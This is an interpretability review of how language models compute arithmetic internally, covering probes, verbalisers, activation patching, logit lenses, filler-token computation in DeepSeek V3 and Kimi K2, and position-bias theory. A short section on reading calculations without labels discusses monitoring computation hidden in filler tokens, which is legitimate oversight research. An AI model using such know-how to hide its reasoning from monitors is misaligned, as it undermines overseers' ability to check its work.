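This evidence is small, informal and limited to one model. The probe and the patches come from an exchange of comments, the patched prompts were worded differently, and most of the figures are given without the number of problems. Differences of a layer or a few percentage points therefore mean little. The large gaps are still worth explaining, and more careful studies support most of the explanations.

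### A reader that does some of the arithmetic

The verbaliser finds the digit far more often than the linear probe does, although both read the same state. The state may contain an unfinished product that the verbaliser completes. The probe had the right digit among its top three guesses in 90% of cases, so the state narrows the choice considerably, and a language model with 7 billion parameters could finish the calculation. Alternatively, the digit may already be in the state, in a form that a linear probe can't read.

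The probe itself may work out part of the answer. It was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20, although Qwen has probably not started multiplying at layer 5. Attention may already have brought some information about the operands to the last token. A probe can use this to make a reasonable guess, because large operands, for example, make some leading digits more likely than others. The 50.8% therefore doesn't show that Qwen is halfway through computing the product.

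Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested how far a probe can do the arithmetic itself, using three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 5, small neural networks trained as probes read each digit of the operands with 88% to 100% accuracy. If these probes could add, they should also have been able to give the first digit of the sum at that layer, but they did so reliably only in deep layers, where accuracy exceeded 90%. So the probes were not simply adding the operands, although they may have refined a partial result. However, they had only about 560 training examples from which to learn addition, whereas Qwen's verbaliser started as a model that could already multiply.

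A probe that fitted the digit as a point on a straight line failed in every layer, while one that fitted it as an angle on a circle reached about 92%. A low score can therefore mean the probe has the wrong form.

Qwen's mistakes provide another way to test whether the verbaliser multiplies the operands itself. If it did, its descriptions should often contain the correct digit when Qwen's answer is wrong. Among 137 wrong digits, the descriptions matched Qwen's digit in 88 cases (64%) and the correct digit in only one. This suggests that the verbaliser depends on something specific to Qwen's calculation. But it started as a copy of Qwen, so it might make the same mistakes independently. Some prompts also contained a wrong digit from an earlier pass, which could have influenced both models.

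Other evaluations also give reason for caution about such verbalisers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that they often report their own knowledge instead of the studied model's. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained new autoencoders for Qwen3-8B and tested them on mathematics problems that the model had to answer immediately. They checked whether each description mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formulas for the roots of a polynomial. Such mentions became more common early in training and then declined, even though the reconstructions kept improving. This may be because details of the prompt help the reconstructor more than details of the calculation do. A mention is also weak evidence that the model used the technique, because a verbaliser that can infer the problem and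 the answer could guess a plausible one.

### Why edited text rarely changes the answer

The experimenter edited the descriptions to test whether Qwen uses what they contain. To change the 6 in 168, for example, the experimenter replaced every "6" in the description with a "7", used the reconstructor to turn the new text into a state, and put that state into Qwen at layer 20. The output changed to the intended digit in only about 5% of cases. Adding the difference between the edited and original states with a large multiplier usually broke the model before it had the intended effect.

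The patching results weaken the low figure as evidence against the descriptions. At layer 20, even real states from problems with a different answer hardly ever changed Qwen's output to that answer, so even an accurate edited description could not be expected to do better. The test was applied too early in the network to distinguish a false description from a true one.

The reconstructor probably adds a second difficulty. In a separate informal test on competition problems, Qwen's reconstructor distinguished between problems but hardly responded when the testers changed the key number within a problem. For most of the easy problems that Qwen solved, the reconstruction was further from the real state than a constant vector was. If the reconstructor is largely insensitive to numbers, replacing a 6 with a 7 will barely change its output.

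Edits work better under other conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit". They changed the description to one about a mouse and added the resulting difference to the model's state, which produced the intended effect about half the time. Replacing the state outright had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when they used the layer where earlier work had located the model's planning. So whether such an edit works can depend on the layer.

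### When a patch starts to work

The patching experiments replaced the states at "=" and at the answer digits already written. The Anthropic researcher used three kinds of replacement for an answer such as 168:

- the state from one other problem with that answer
- the average state over all problems with exactly that answer
- for each digit, the average state over problems with that digit in the same place.

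A single state from 12×14 might change the answer to 168 only because it contains 12 and 14. Averaging states across problems that share an answer or digit largely avoids this problem, as in Yan's edits to single digits of a sum. Few products equal 168, so the average for that answer may retain some information about the operands, but the average for a single digit covers many more problems. When an edit at layer 24 using such an average changes the output, the state very probably contains the answer, or its digits, in a form that the remaining layers can use.

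All three replacements had little effect at layer 20 and their full effect by layer 24. Qwen may already have computed a partial result by layer 20, but patching it there could have little effect because later layers can still fetch the original operands and overwrite it.

Huang and Chang found a similar delay in their shape-counting model. The model gives its answer from one special position, and a probe could read the count there with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers. But replacing the state at that position changed the answer only when done in the final layers. They suggest that attention was still writing new information into that position.

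### Why the logit lens lags

By layer 24, patched states determine Qwen's answer, but the logit lens hardly shows it. The two methods treat the remaining layers differently. With F for the effect of all layers after 24, the scores are

logit lens: U · norm(h(24, t))

patching: U · norm(F(h(24, t)))

where F may also take in information from earlier positions. The lens skips F. If the answer is in the state but not yet in the format that the output step expects, a patch can still succeed because the last layers convert it. Yan found the same order in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where probes could identify sums several layers before the logit lens did.

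A tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, can reduce the lag. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) used one to trace how a model arrives at "worst" after reading "the best of times". The relevant components were readable from layer 3 with the tuned lens, but became readable only at layers 9 to 11 with the ordinary lens.

The correction brings back the problem of a reader that does some of the work. Training teaches the tuned lens to predict the model's final output, so it may show an answer that the model has yet to work out. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this objection: on problems with unstated intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to skip them and show the final answer. It also describes an alternative, the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes to a state affect the model's last layer. For each layer ℓ it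 computes

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over many prompts and positions, where L is the last layer and t′ is the same or a later position. Multiplying a state by J(ℓ) before the output step gives a rough estimate of what the later layers will make of it. Since J(ℓ) comes from the model's own responses and not from training on its answers, the Jacobian lens has less opportunity to solve the problem itself. But it replaces all the later layers with one average linear step, so it can miss a conversion that depends on the particular prompt.

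Barez and colleagues note that a digit appearing under the logit lens shows at most what someone could recover from the state, not what the model uses. A reading is more convincing when transplanting the state also changes the answer, as in the experiments on filler tokens in the next section.

### The question each method answers

*PatchLens* (2026), a tool that explains interpretability methods to non-experts, introduces each method through the question it answers. For patching, the question is which components would change the output if someone changed them. The methods used on base digits and products can be set out in the same way:

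| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Can a simple formula recover this quantity from the state? |
| Verbaliser | What can a language model infer from the state? |
| Logit lens | Which token would the model favour if it skipped the remaining layers? |
| Edited description | Does the reconstructor turn the new words into a state that changes the output? |
| Patching a state | Does this state determine the answer from this layer on? |
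| Patching a route | Which differences between two prompts reach the output through this link? |
| Blocking a link | Does the model need what passes through it? |

These questions leave open where Qwen multiplies 7 by 24. Answering that would require finding a component that takes the operands as input and outputs the product, as Feucht and colleagues did for sums in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Given the patching results, the MLPs between layers 20 and 24 seem a good place to start.

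## Arithmetic at filler tokens in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

In a prompt like "42+20=", only "=" follows the 20, so a model has little room to add the numbers anywhere except at the last token. Researchers can give it more positions to compute at by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Although the dots are the same for every question, the model's internal states at those positions can contain information from the question.

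In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer some questions better with filler dots. The researchers could read intermediate results at the dots, and replacing the stored states there pushed the model towards a different answer.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that models learned to use filler tokens only with specific, dense supervision. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that many later models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, benefit from filler without special training. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, improved from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. Outside researchers can inspect the internal states of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, but not those of Claude models.

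### Four tasks with an unwritten step

Each of the four tasks requires an intermediate result that the model has no chance to write down:

| Task | Example | Unwritten result | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 35 | 54%, 72% | – |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
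| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | Chandigarh | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21. What is 2cad − 29? | cad = 79 | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

The prompts also contained five solved examples with the same kind of filler. The equations included variables that did not affect the answer, and Kimi K2 received a slightly easier version.

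Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler in DeepSeek V3 on the first task, while scrambled sequences did about ten percentage points worse. Accuracy rose as the filler got longer, then levelled off and eventually fell. The net gain on two facts was small, but counting filler corrected 135 wrong answers among 1,500 questions in DeepSeek V3, so it must also have made many right answers wrong.

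Filler doesn't help with all arithmetic. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, DeepSeek V3 scored 16.7% without filler and 18.0% with it on nested expressions with five to seven operations, a difference that could easily be chance. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found a similar contrast in the later DeepSeek V3.2. Filler raised its accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 70.6% to 77.9% but did not help with nested expressions.

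### Why the filler has to follow the question

Brauer and colleagues found no gain when they put the filler before the question. The causal mask explains this, because it lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the dots come first, their states are the same whether the question is about tungsten or copper, so they cannot contain 74 as a retrieved fact. Dots after the question can attend to the word "tungsten", and the last token can then attend to the dots. A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the same explanation.

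Baherwani and colleagues compared the two arrangements in Claude Opus 4.5, with the word "pause" repeated as filler:

| Task | No filler | Filler before the question | Filler after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 73.4% | 80.7% |
| Nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 44.2% | 52.5% |

The mask rules out only work on the particular question at the filler tokens. Filler could still help in a more general way, for instance by changing how the model distributes its attention. A general effect of this kind seems to occur in Qwen3-235B. In one multiplication test without solved examples, counting filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from reading any earlier text. A gain from filler therefore doesn't by itself show that the model calculates at the filler tokens.

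Filler tokens also don't make the network deeper. A state at a dot after layer 20 can influence the last token only from layer 21 onwards, so the number of layers still limits how many sequential steps the model can perform. The extra positions give it room to work in parallel, such as by looking up tungsten at one dot and carbon at another.

### A relay through the dots

Brauer and colleagues measured attention in DeepSeek V3 on questions with one fact to see whether the last token attends to the filler. Without filler, the last token's attention to the question peaked at 15.8% in layer 40. With filler, only 3% to 4% of its attention in that layer went to the question, while 13% went to the filler when there were ten dots and 18% when there were 100. In the middle layers, 5% to 12% of the dots' attention went to the question, and later dots also attended to earlier ones. With or without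 filler, most of the last token's attention went to the instructions and solved examples.

Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from question to filler to answer. The attention weights fit that description, but they show only where heads read, not what they copy. Adding 100 tokens to a prompt would probably draw some attention away from the question even if the tokens were useless. Some direct attention from the answer to the question also remains, at 3% to 4%, which matters for the transplants below.

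### Where the addends and the sum appear

Brauer and colleagues next applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. For each quantity, they checked how often the highest-ranked number was exactly the right one. These are the best sites in DeepSeek V3 for two-fact questions that it answered correctly with ten dots:

| Quantity | Position | Layer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
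| First addend | The label "Filler:", just before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second addend | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The position that predicts the answer | 59 | 88.5% |

In DeepSeek V3, the first addend tends to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer in the last layers. Kimi K2 shows the same general pattern. The exact filler position means little, since the second addend's peak moved by four positions when the researchers used a more precise version of DeepSeek V3. A Jacobian lens found the same best sites as the logit lens.

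The sum is easiest to read at the last token, where it has to appear because the model is about to output it. This part of the pattern is therefore not evidence that the model adds at the filler dots. It is consistent with the model storing the two atomic numbers at the dots and adding them at the last token.

In the systems of equations, the intermediate values spread across the dots but kept the order in which they appear across layers without filler (50, 100, 79, 158 and 129 in the example). When the model could write out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) reports a similar delay in Qwen2.5-7B. On one type of problem, probes read an intermediate value with 50.5% accuracy before the written steps and 100% once the model had begun writing them. Brauer and colleagues conclude that a calculation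 over dots looks more like the usual single pass, spread over more positions, than like written reasoning. Filler also adds no depth, which supports their conclusion.

A value can be readable at a filler token without affecting the answer. Merin trained small transformers on a two-step puzzle with six filler tokens in the middle. Probes could read the intermediate value at the filler tokens, but the models used it from a semicolon just before them.

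### Transplanting the filler

Brauer and colleagues therefore tested whether DeepSeek V3 uses what its filler tokens contain. They ran the model on a donor question, saved the keys and values that later positions read from the filler in every layer, and inserted them into a run on a target question, leaving the target question itself in place.

The first test used 500 pairs of one-fact questions, each pair adding the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the transplant raised the donor's answer from about rank 96 to about rank 11 among the model's possible next tokens. In 13% of pairs it ranked first, so the model gave the donor's answer.

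So the transplant usually has an effect but doesn't determine the answer. One likely reason is that the last token can still attend directly to the target's question, so it receives evidence for two different facts. The donor's answer won more often, in 22% of cases, when the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. This fits a competition between two routes, although the uncertainty range for that figure is 15% to 32%.

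DeepSeek V3's vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, so rank 96 is already high, probably because the prompt makes numbers likely in general. Approximate information about the donor's answer might be enough to raise its rank further, so full swaps are better evidence that the filler carries an exact value.

The systems of equations, which involve no retrieved facts, gave a similar result. Across 409 pairs, the donor's answer moved from about rank 236 to 15. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases but matched the donor's in only 6.4%. Most changes therefore produced neither the target's answer nor the donor's, perhaps because the last token combined incompatible parts of the two calculations.

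For questions with two facts, Brauer and colleagues checked whether the location of each addend matters. They used pairs that differed in only one addend and transplanted either all 53 filler positions, only those where the logit lens often showed that addend, or only the rest:

| Addend that differs | Positions transplanted | Ranks gained by the donor's answer | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
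| First | 12 that show it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 that show it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

A few positions, identified in advance with the logit lens, account for most of the effect. This is the study's best evidence that the model uses the addends readable with the logit lens.

The transplants do not show where the model looked up the numbers. It could retrieve 74 at the word "tungsten" and then pass it on through the dots. Qwen2.5-7B does something similar. Merin gave it prompts asking for the capital of the country in which a city lies. Replacing the internal state at the city's name with the one for a city in another country changed the answer to that other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. The model therefore has the country available at the city's name, well before the last token.

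The transplants also don't show whether the dots in the one-fact task carry the fact or the finished sum. If the donor question asks for the atomic number of aluminium (13) plus 20, and the target asks for the atomic number of molybdenum (42) plus 20, a transplant that makes the model output 33 may have supplied either the 13 or the 33. A donor with a different added number would help, as it did for the patch between "13+20=" and "42+35=" at the start. If the donor were aluminium plus 35, an output of 33 would mean the dots had supplied only the 13 and the model had then added the target's 20. An output of 48 would mean the dots had supplied the finished sum or both numbers.

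### When the sum fails

The addends are still readable when DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 get a two-fact question wrong. For each question, Brauer and colleagues combined the logit-lens readings from all filler positions into one ranked list of numbers, using prompts with ten dots:

| Model and outcome | Both addends in the top two | Correct sum in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, right answer | 34.0% | 21.7% |
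| DeepSeek V3, wrong answer | 55.4% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2, right answer | 72.4% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2, wrong answer | 81.8% | 0.7% |

Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models usually retrieve both facts and then fail to combine them. The addends seem easier to find after a wrong answer partly because the sum no longer competes with them for the top two places.

The missing sum is weaker evidence than the addends that are present, because the test checks only for the correct sum. If a model adds 74 and 6 and gets 81, the test does not count the 81, so "fails to combine them" also covers adding them incorrectly. The models fail in other ways on other tasks. When they gave the wrong letter of a capital's name, the capital was harder to find at the dots, which suggests that they had sometimes not retrieved it.

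### Reading a calculation without knowing the answer

The researchers in these experiments knew which number to look for, but someone monitoring a model usually doesn't, and a row of dots doesn't show what the model is computing. Filler can also help a model follow an instruction that its visible work doesn't reveal. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" instead of giving the product whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on even products did not fall.

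Brauer and colleagues built a decoding method that needs no labels and no training. With p(v | ℓ, t) for the probability that the logit lens gives to token v at layer ℓ and filler position t, its score for a token is essentially

score(v) = Σ [p(v | ℓ, t) − average of p(v | ℓ, t) over all questions]

summed over the filler positions and the second half of the layers. Subtracting the average removes tokens that appear for every question, such as punctuation. The 50 highest-scoring tokens then go to a second language model, the judge, which has to guess what number or name the first model was working with. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

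The results below cover questions that the models answered correctly. A success means that the intermediate result (or, in the two-fact task, both addends) appeared among the top two tokens of the relevant kind or the judge's top two guesses.

| Task and model | Top two tokens, no judge | Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
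| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Brauer and colleagues ran three controls to check whether the judge, Sonnet, was just guessing well. When they gave it the token list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1%. In the other two controls, they changed the lists for two-fact questions. With only the numbers left, Sonnet did about as well as the top two tokens alone, scoring 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and 73.1% for Kimi K2. When they replaced only the two addends with random numbers, it scored 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2.

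They conclude that the judge chooses among numbers in the list instead of producing its own. The last control only partly supports this. In 39.2% of the DeepSeek V3 questions, Sonnet named both addends although neither appeared in the list as a number. It probably derived them from element names in the list, such as 74 from "tungsten". Those names also occur in the question, so finding them at the dots doesn't show that DeepSeek V3 had retrieved the atomic numbers.

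The systems of equations avoid this difficulty. Their variable names are meaningless, so the judge has no context to use and adds almost nothing. The method still finds the middle value from the tokens alone in 82.1% of cases. This is the clearest demonstration that an unwritten step of a calculation can be recovered from the filler.

The method has so far worked on problems whose intermediate results are single numbers or names. Brauer and colleagues did not test a model that was trying to hide its calculation. The logit lens can also miss information that is not yet in the model's output format.

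### Whether the last token still does the adding

Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B can do a whole three-number sum at the last token. The results from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 need not conflict with that, because the two studies differ in at least three ways.

The first difference is the length of the prompt. Llama-3-8B's prompts had almost no positions after the last number, so the experiment could not have found computation at filler tokens even if the model is capable of it. Second, most of the questions with filler require the model to retrieve a fact, while "42+20+15=" already contains the numbers it needs. The systems of equations require no retrieval, but the model has to connect names with values, as in the Python programs on which Llama-3-8B's reduced version failed. Third, DeepSeek V3 is larger. It has about 60 layers and 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about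 37 billion for each token, compared with 32 layers and 8 billion parameters in Llama-3-8B.

To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter could give DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3-8B the same sums in two forms, such as "42+20" and "the atomic number of molybdenum plus the atomic number of calcium", each with and without 50 dots. In the prompts with dots, the experimenter would replace the keys and values at the dots with averages over many questions of the same form. This would remove the information at the dots about the particular numbers without changing the prompt's length.

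If the replacement lowered accuracy even for "42+20" in both models, the extra positions alone would be enough to move some of the computation away from the last token. If it lowered accuracy only for the element names, the dots would mainly be used to retrieve facts or pass them on. If it lowered accuracy in DeepSeek V3 but not in Llama-3-8B, on questions that both can answer, the difference would come from the models' size or training.

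## The theorem that early tokens dominate, and whether it restricts where sums are computed

The experiments so far locate arithmetic in particular models, whereas a theorem would apply to every model that meets its assumptions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that as a causal transformer made only of attention layers gets deeper, the first token comes to dominate the state at every position. That seems hard to reconcile with Llama-3-8B adding at the last token, or with DeepSeek V3 keeping atomic numbers at dots near the end of a prompt.

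The theorem doesn't restrict where a model computes sums. It describes a limit that no model capable of addition can reach. It also concerns how much each input token contributes to a state, whereas the location of a sum depends on where the model combines those contributions. The theory may still matter for sums whose operands are far apart in a long text.

### What the theorem proves

Wu and colleagues analyse a network with one attention head per layer. Let A(ℓ) be the matrix of attention weights in layer ℓ, in which row t lists how much position t reads from each position. Let X(ℓ) be the matrix whose rows are the states after that layer. Then

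X(ℓ) = A(ℓ) · X(ℓ−1) · W(ℓ)

where the value matrix W(ℓ) is the same for all positions. Applying this L times gives

X(L) = P · X(0) · W(1) ⋯ W(L), with P = A(L) · A(L−1) ⋯ A(1)

The product P is the simplest form of attention rollout. Its entry P(t, s) is the weight of input token s in the state at position t after L layers, and each row adds up to one.

The theorem has two assumptions. The query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores, must stay below some fixed size in every layer. The product of the value matrices must also stay bounded, however many layers the network has. Under these conditions P(t, 1) approaches 1 for every position t as the number of layers grows. For every later token s, the weight shrinks at least exponentially:

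P(t, s) ≤ C · (1 − (s − 1)ε)^(L−1)

with C and ε constants between 0 and 1.

The proof first shows that the softmax gives every permitted position a weight of at least some ε > 0, because bounded matrices produce bounded attention scores. Attention therefore can't disconnect a link that the mask allows, as Lee and Clark (2026) put it in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*.

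The rest of the proof is easiest to follow as a random walk from the output back to the input. The walk starts at the last token in the last layer. At each layer it moves to a position chosen with the attention weights as probabilities, and P(t, s) is the chance that a walk from t ends at s. Because of the causal mask, each step stays in place or goes left. From any position at or after s, the chance of stepping to the left of s is at least (s − 1)ε, and the walk can then never return to s or any later position. The first token can attend only to itself, so a walk that reaches it stays there.

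Early tokens also have more paths to the end of the prompt. In "42+20=", with four tokens and three layers, 10 different paths lead to "=" from "42", 6 from "+", 3 from "20" and 1 from "=". Most of the paths from "42" pass through the positions in between, and Lee and Clark call these indirect paths a runway. They point out that the last token can reduce its own attention to "42" but can't separate out what those positions have already absorbed from it.

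Wu and colleagues prove that the first token still dominates when each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, but this takes more layers. If all tokens can attend to a prefix of several tokens, the tokens in that prefix share the dominant influence. Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens counteract the shift towards the start. ALiBi, a common scheme, lowers the attention score by m for each position of distance, and after L layers the most influential token lies about L/(e^m − 1) positions back. Greater depth therefore shifts influence towards the start even when each layer favours recent tokens.

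### Four tokens with uniform attention

Suppose every position in "42+20=" divides its attention equally among the tokens it can read. The first token reads only itself, the second gives each of two tokens 1/2, and the last gives each of four tokens 1/4. After two layers, the last token's weight on "42" is the average of the weights that the four positions had on it after one layer:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 ≈ 0.52

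Repeating the step gives the last token's weights on all four inputs:

| Layers | "42" | "+" | "20" | "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives an exact formula for uniform attention. For the first of four tokens, it reduces to

1 − 3/2^L + 3/3^L − 1/4^L

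which gives 0.25, 0.52 and 0.72 for one, two and three layers, and more than 0.999 after 12.

Real attention is far from uniform, which can make the theorem's guarantee very weak. A safe value for ε is 1/(n · e^M), where n is the number of tokens and M is the largest difference between two attention scores in the same row. With four tokens and differences of up to 10, ε is about 0.00001. After 32 layers, the bound would still allow the later tokens more than 99.9% of the weight. The limit holds for any positive ε, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a 32-layer model is close to it.

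The network in the theorem also has no residual connections and no MLPs. Without residual connections, each layer replaces the state at a position with a mixture of earlier states instead of adding to it. Leaving out the MLPs matters less for tracing how information moves between positions, but MLPs do most of the addition in Llama-3-8B, so the theorem can't describe how the sum is computed.

### Adding the residual connection

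Trained models don't show the predicted collapse onto the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe this mismatch as an open problem and resolve it by including the residual path. They replace each attention matrix with

R(ℓ) = (1 − λ(ℓ)) · I + λ(ℓ) · A(ℓ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every state in place. The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the relative strength of the attention path. A value of 1 restores the attention-only model. An older version of rollout fixes λ at 1/2 in every layer.

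Herasimchyk and colleagues instead measure λ separately for each layer. With x for the residual stream before the attention update, a for the update and x + a for the stream afterwards, they compute

λ = (‖x + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖x + a‖)

If x has length 9 and a has length 1, λ is 0.1 when they point the same way and about 0.06 when they are at right angles.

A mixing weight of 0.1 changes the four-token example considerably. In each layer, the last token keeps 0.9 of its state through the residual path and gets another 0.1 × 1/4 by reading itself, a total of 0.925. After three layers its weight on itself is 0.925³, or about 0.79. These are its weights on all four inputs:

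| Layers, with λ = 0.1 | "42" | "+" | "20" | "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The early bias returns slowly with depth, as the last token's weight on itself halves about every nine layers. With λ fixed at 1/2, that weight would fall below one millionth after 32 layers, so a residual path alone does not prevent collapse if the mixing is strong.

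### Three forces and two limits

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of layers, each additional layer moves the last token's weights towards earlier tokens or leaves them unchanged. They also prove that a smaller λ or a positional encoding that favours recent tokens moves weight towards those tokens. When these effects balance, the weights are often U-shaped, high at both ends of the prompt and low in the middle. The theory doesn't guarantee this shape, and the paper gives a three-token counterexample in which the middle token gets the most weight.

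The results require that later positions attend, on the whole, to later tokens. More exactly, for any cut-off k, a later position must not give a larger share of its attention to the first k tokens than an earlier position does. Uniform attention satisfies this condition. The matrices that Herasimchyk and colleagues use for real models very nearly satisfy it too. These matrices average attention over many heads and, where attention depends on the text, over many texts.

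A head with a specific role in addition can easily violate the condition. For example, a head might attend mostly to "42" from the "=" position, but mostly to "20" itself from the "20" position. The later position then attends more to the start of the prompt than the earlier one does. Llama-3-8B's addition depends on a few heads that fetch particular operands, and these heads would have little effect on an average over all heads.

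With infinitely many layers, all the weight ends up on the first token, as in the original theorem, exactly when the values of λ over all layers add up to infinity. If the sum is finite, every token keeps some weight on itself. A constant λ of 0.1 therefore still leads to collapse. If λ instead started at 0.1 and halved in each layer, the sum would be 0.2, and the last token in the example would still have a weight of about 0.86 on itself after infinitely many layers.

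A trained model has a fixed number of layers, so neither limit applies to it directly. Its measured mixing weights always have a finite total, and we can't know whether that total would stay finite if layers were added without end. The practical question is how much mixing has accumulated by the last layer.

### Comparison with measured influence

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared three versions of rollout with the influence of input tokens in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used 256-token passages from three text collections, for 30 comparisons in all. They measured influence as how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responds to a small change in each input vector, averaged over many passages.

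They measure the mismatch as the average distance influence would have to move along the prompt to turn one profile into the other, divided by the prompt's length. The mean mismatch was 0.62 for attention-only rollout, 0.60 with λ fixed at 1/2 and 0.09 with measured mixing weights. On a 256-token prompt, 0.62 is about 158 positions and 0.09 is about 23.

The result doesn't depend on gradients. When they set one input vector at a time to zero and recorded the change in the predicted token's logit, the mean distances were 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. The two measures of influence differed by 0.06 on average, so the uncertainty in the target is comparable to much of the remaining mismatch. At 2,048 tokens, the version with measured mixing weights still fitted best in all ten models, with distances between 0.04 and 0.16, but fixed mixing fitted almost as well in two of the smaller ALiBi models.

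The fit depends on how the mixing weight is defined. A simpler definition divides the length of the attention update by the combined length of the update and the stream. With it, the mean distance was 0.24 instead of 0.10 on one of the text collections. The fit was better for some ALiBi models but much worse for all the models with rotary encodings, the type that Llama and Qwen use.

In a second experiment, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied all attention outputs in six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and used the theory to predict how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would shift. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted shifts were usually too large. For Qwen2.5-7B with attention outputs multiplied by 0.8, the theory predicted a gain of 5.3 percentage points for the last 26 tokens, but the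 measured gain was 2.2. The prediction ignores that changing attention outputs also changes what later layers attend to.

### The same bias before training

The U shape appears even in an untrained model. Chowdhury measured the influence of each of 2,048 input positions in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. At that stage queries and keys are unrelated, so attention is close to uniform. The formula for uniform attention with a constant mixing weight gave almost the same ranking of positions as the measurements, with a correlation of 0.99. Removing the rotary encoding made practically no difference.

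The U shape remained in the trained version of the same model, and the ratio between the most and least influential positions grew from about 100 to about 1,000. Training also added sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model showed peaks at the boundaries, while the untrained model did not. A trained model can therefore give a middle position much more influence than the U shape would suggest.

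The untrained network can't add, yet it is biased towards the ends of the prompt in the same general way as a trained model. That bias alone therefore isn't evidence of where a trained model computes sums. Darade and Thorat's results with untrained networks are a reason for similar caution about probes.

### From collapse to location

Someone might still argue that the theorem restricts arithmetic. Depth moves weight towards the first token and large models are deep, so the computations in their later layers must depend mainly on that token, and perhaps happen at its position.

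The causal mask prevents a model from computing a sum at the first token, because that token's state can't depend on any later token. Depth can increase the first token's influence on other states without giving that token information about what follows.

Complete collapse would therefore make addition impossible instead of moving the computation to the start of the sequence. If the last token's state depended only on Llama's constant beginning-of-sequence marker, the model would give the same answer to every question. For two operands from 0 to 100, the best constant answer is 100, which is correct for about 1% of the pairs. Llama-3-8B answered 96% of such sums correctly, so it can't be close to complete collapse in any sense that matters for addition.

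The timing of the transfer also suggests that the residual stream preserves the operands. In Llama-3-8B, the last token receives the operands from their own positions only after about 15 layers. With uniform attention and no residual path, the state at "20" in the four-token example would by then retain less than one ten-millionth of its original weight.

Partial collapse is harder to interpret, because a small weight doesn't imply that little information remains. Suppose the last token's state contains the vectors for "42" and "20" with weights of only 0.02 each, and the rest comes from a marker that is the same for every sum. The two small contributions then contain everything that distinguishes one sum from another. A later MLP can subtract the constant part and amplify what remains. Numerical precision and interference from other signals limit this, but the theorem doesn't account for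 either.

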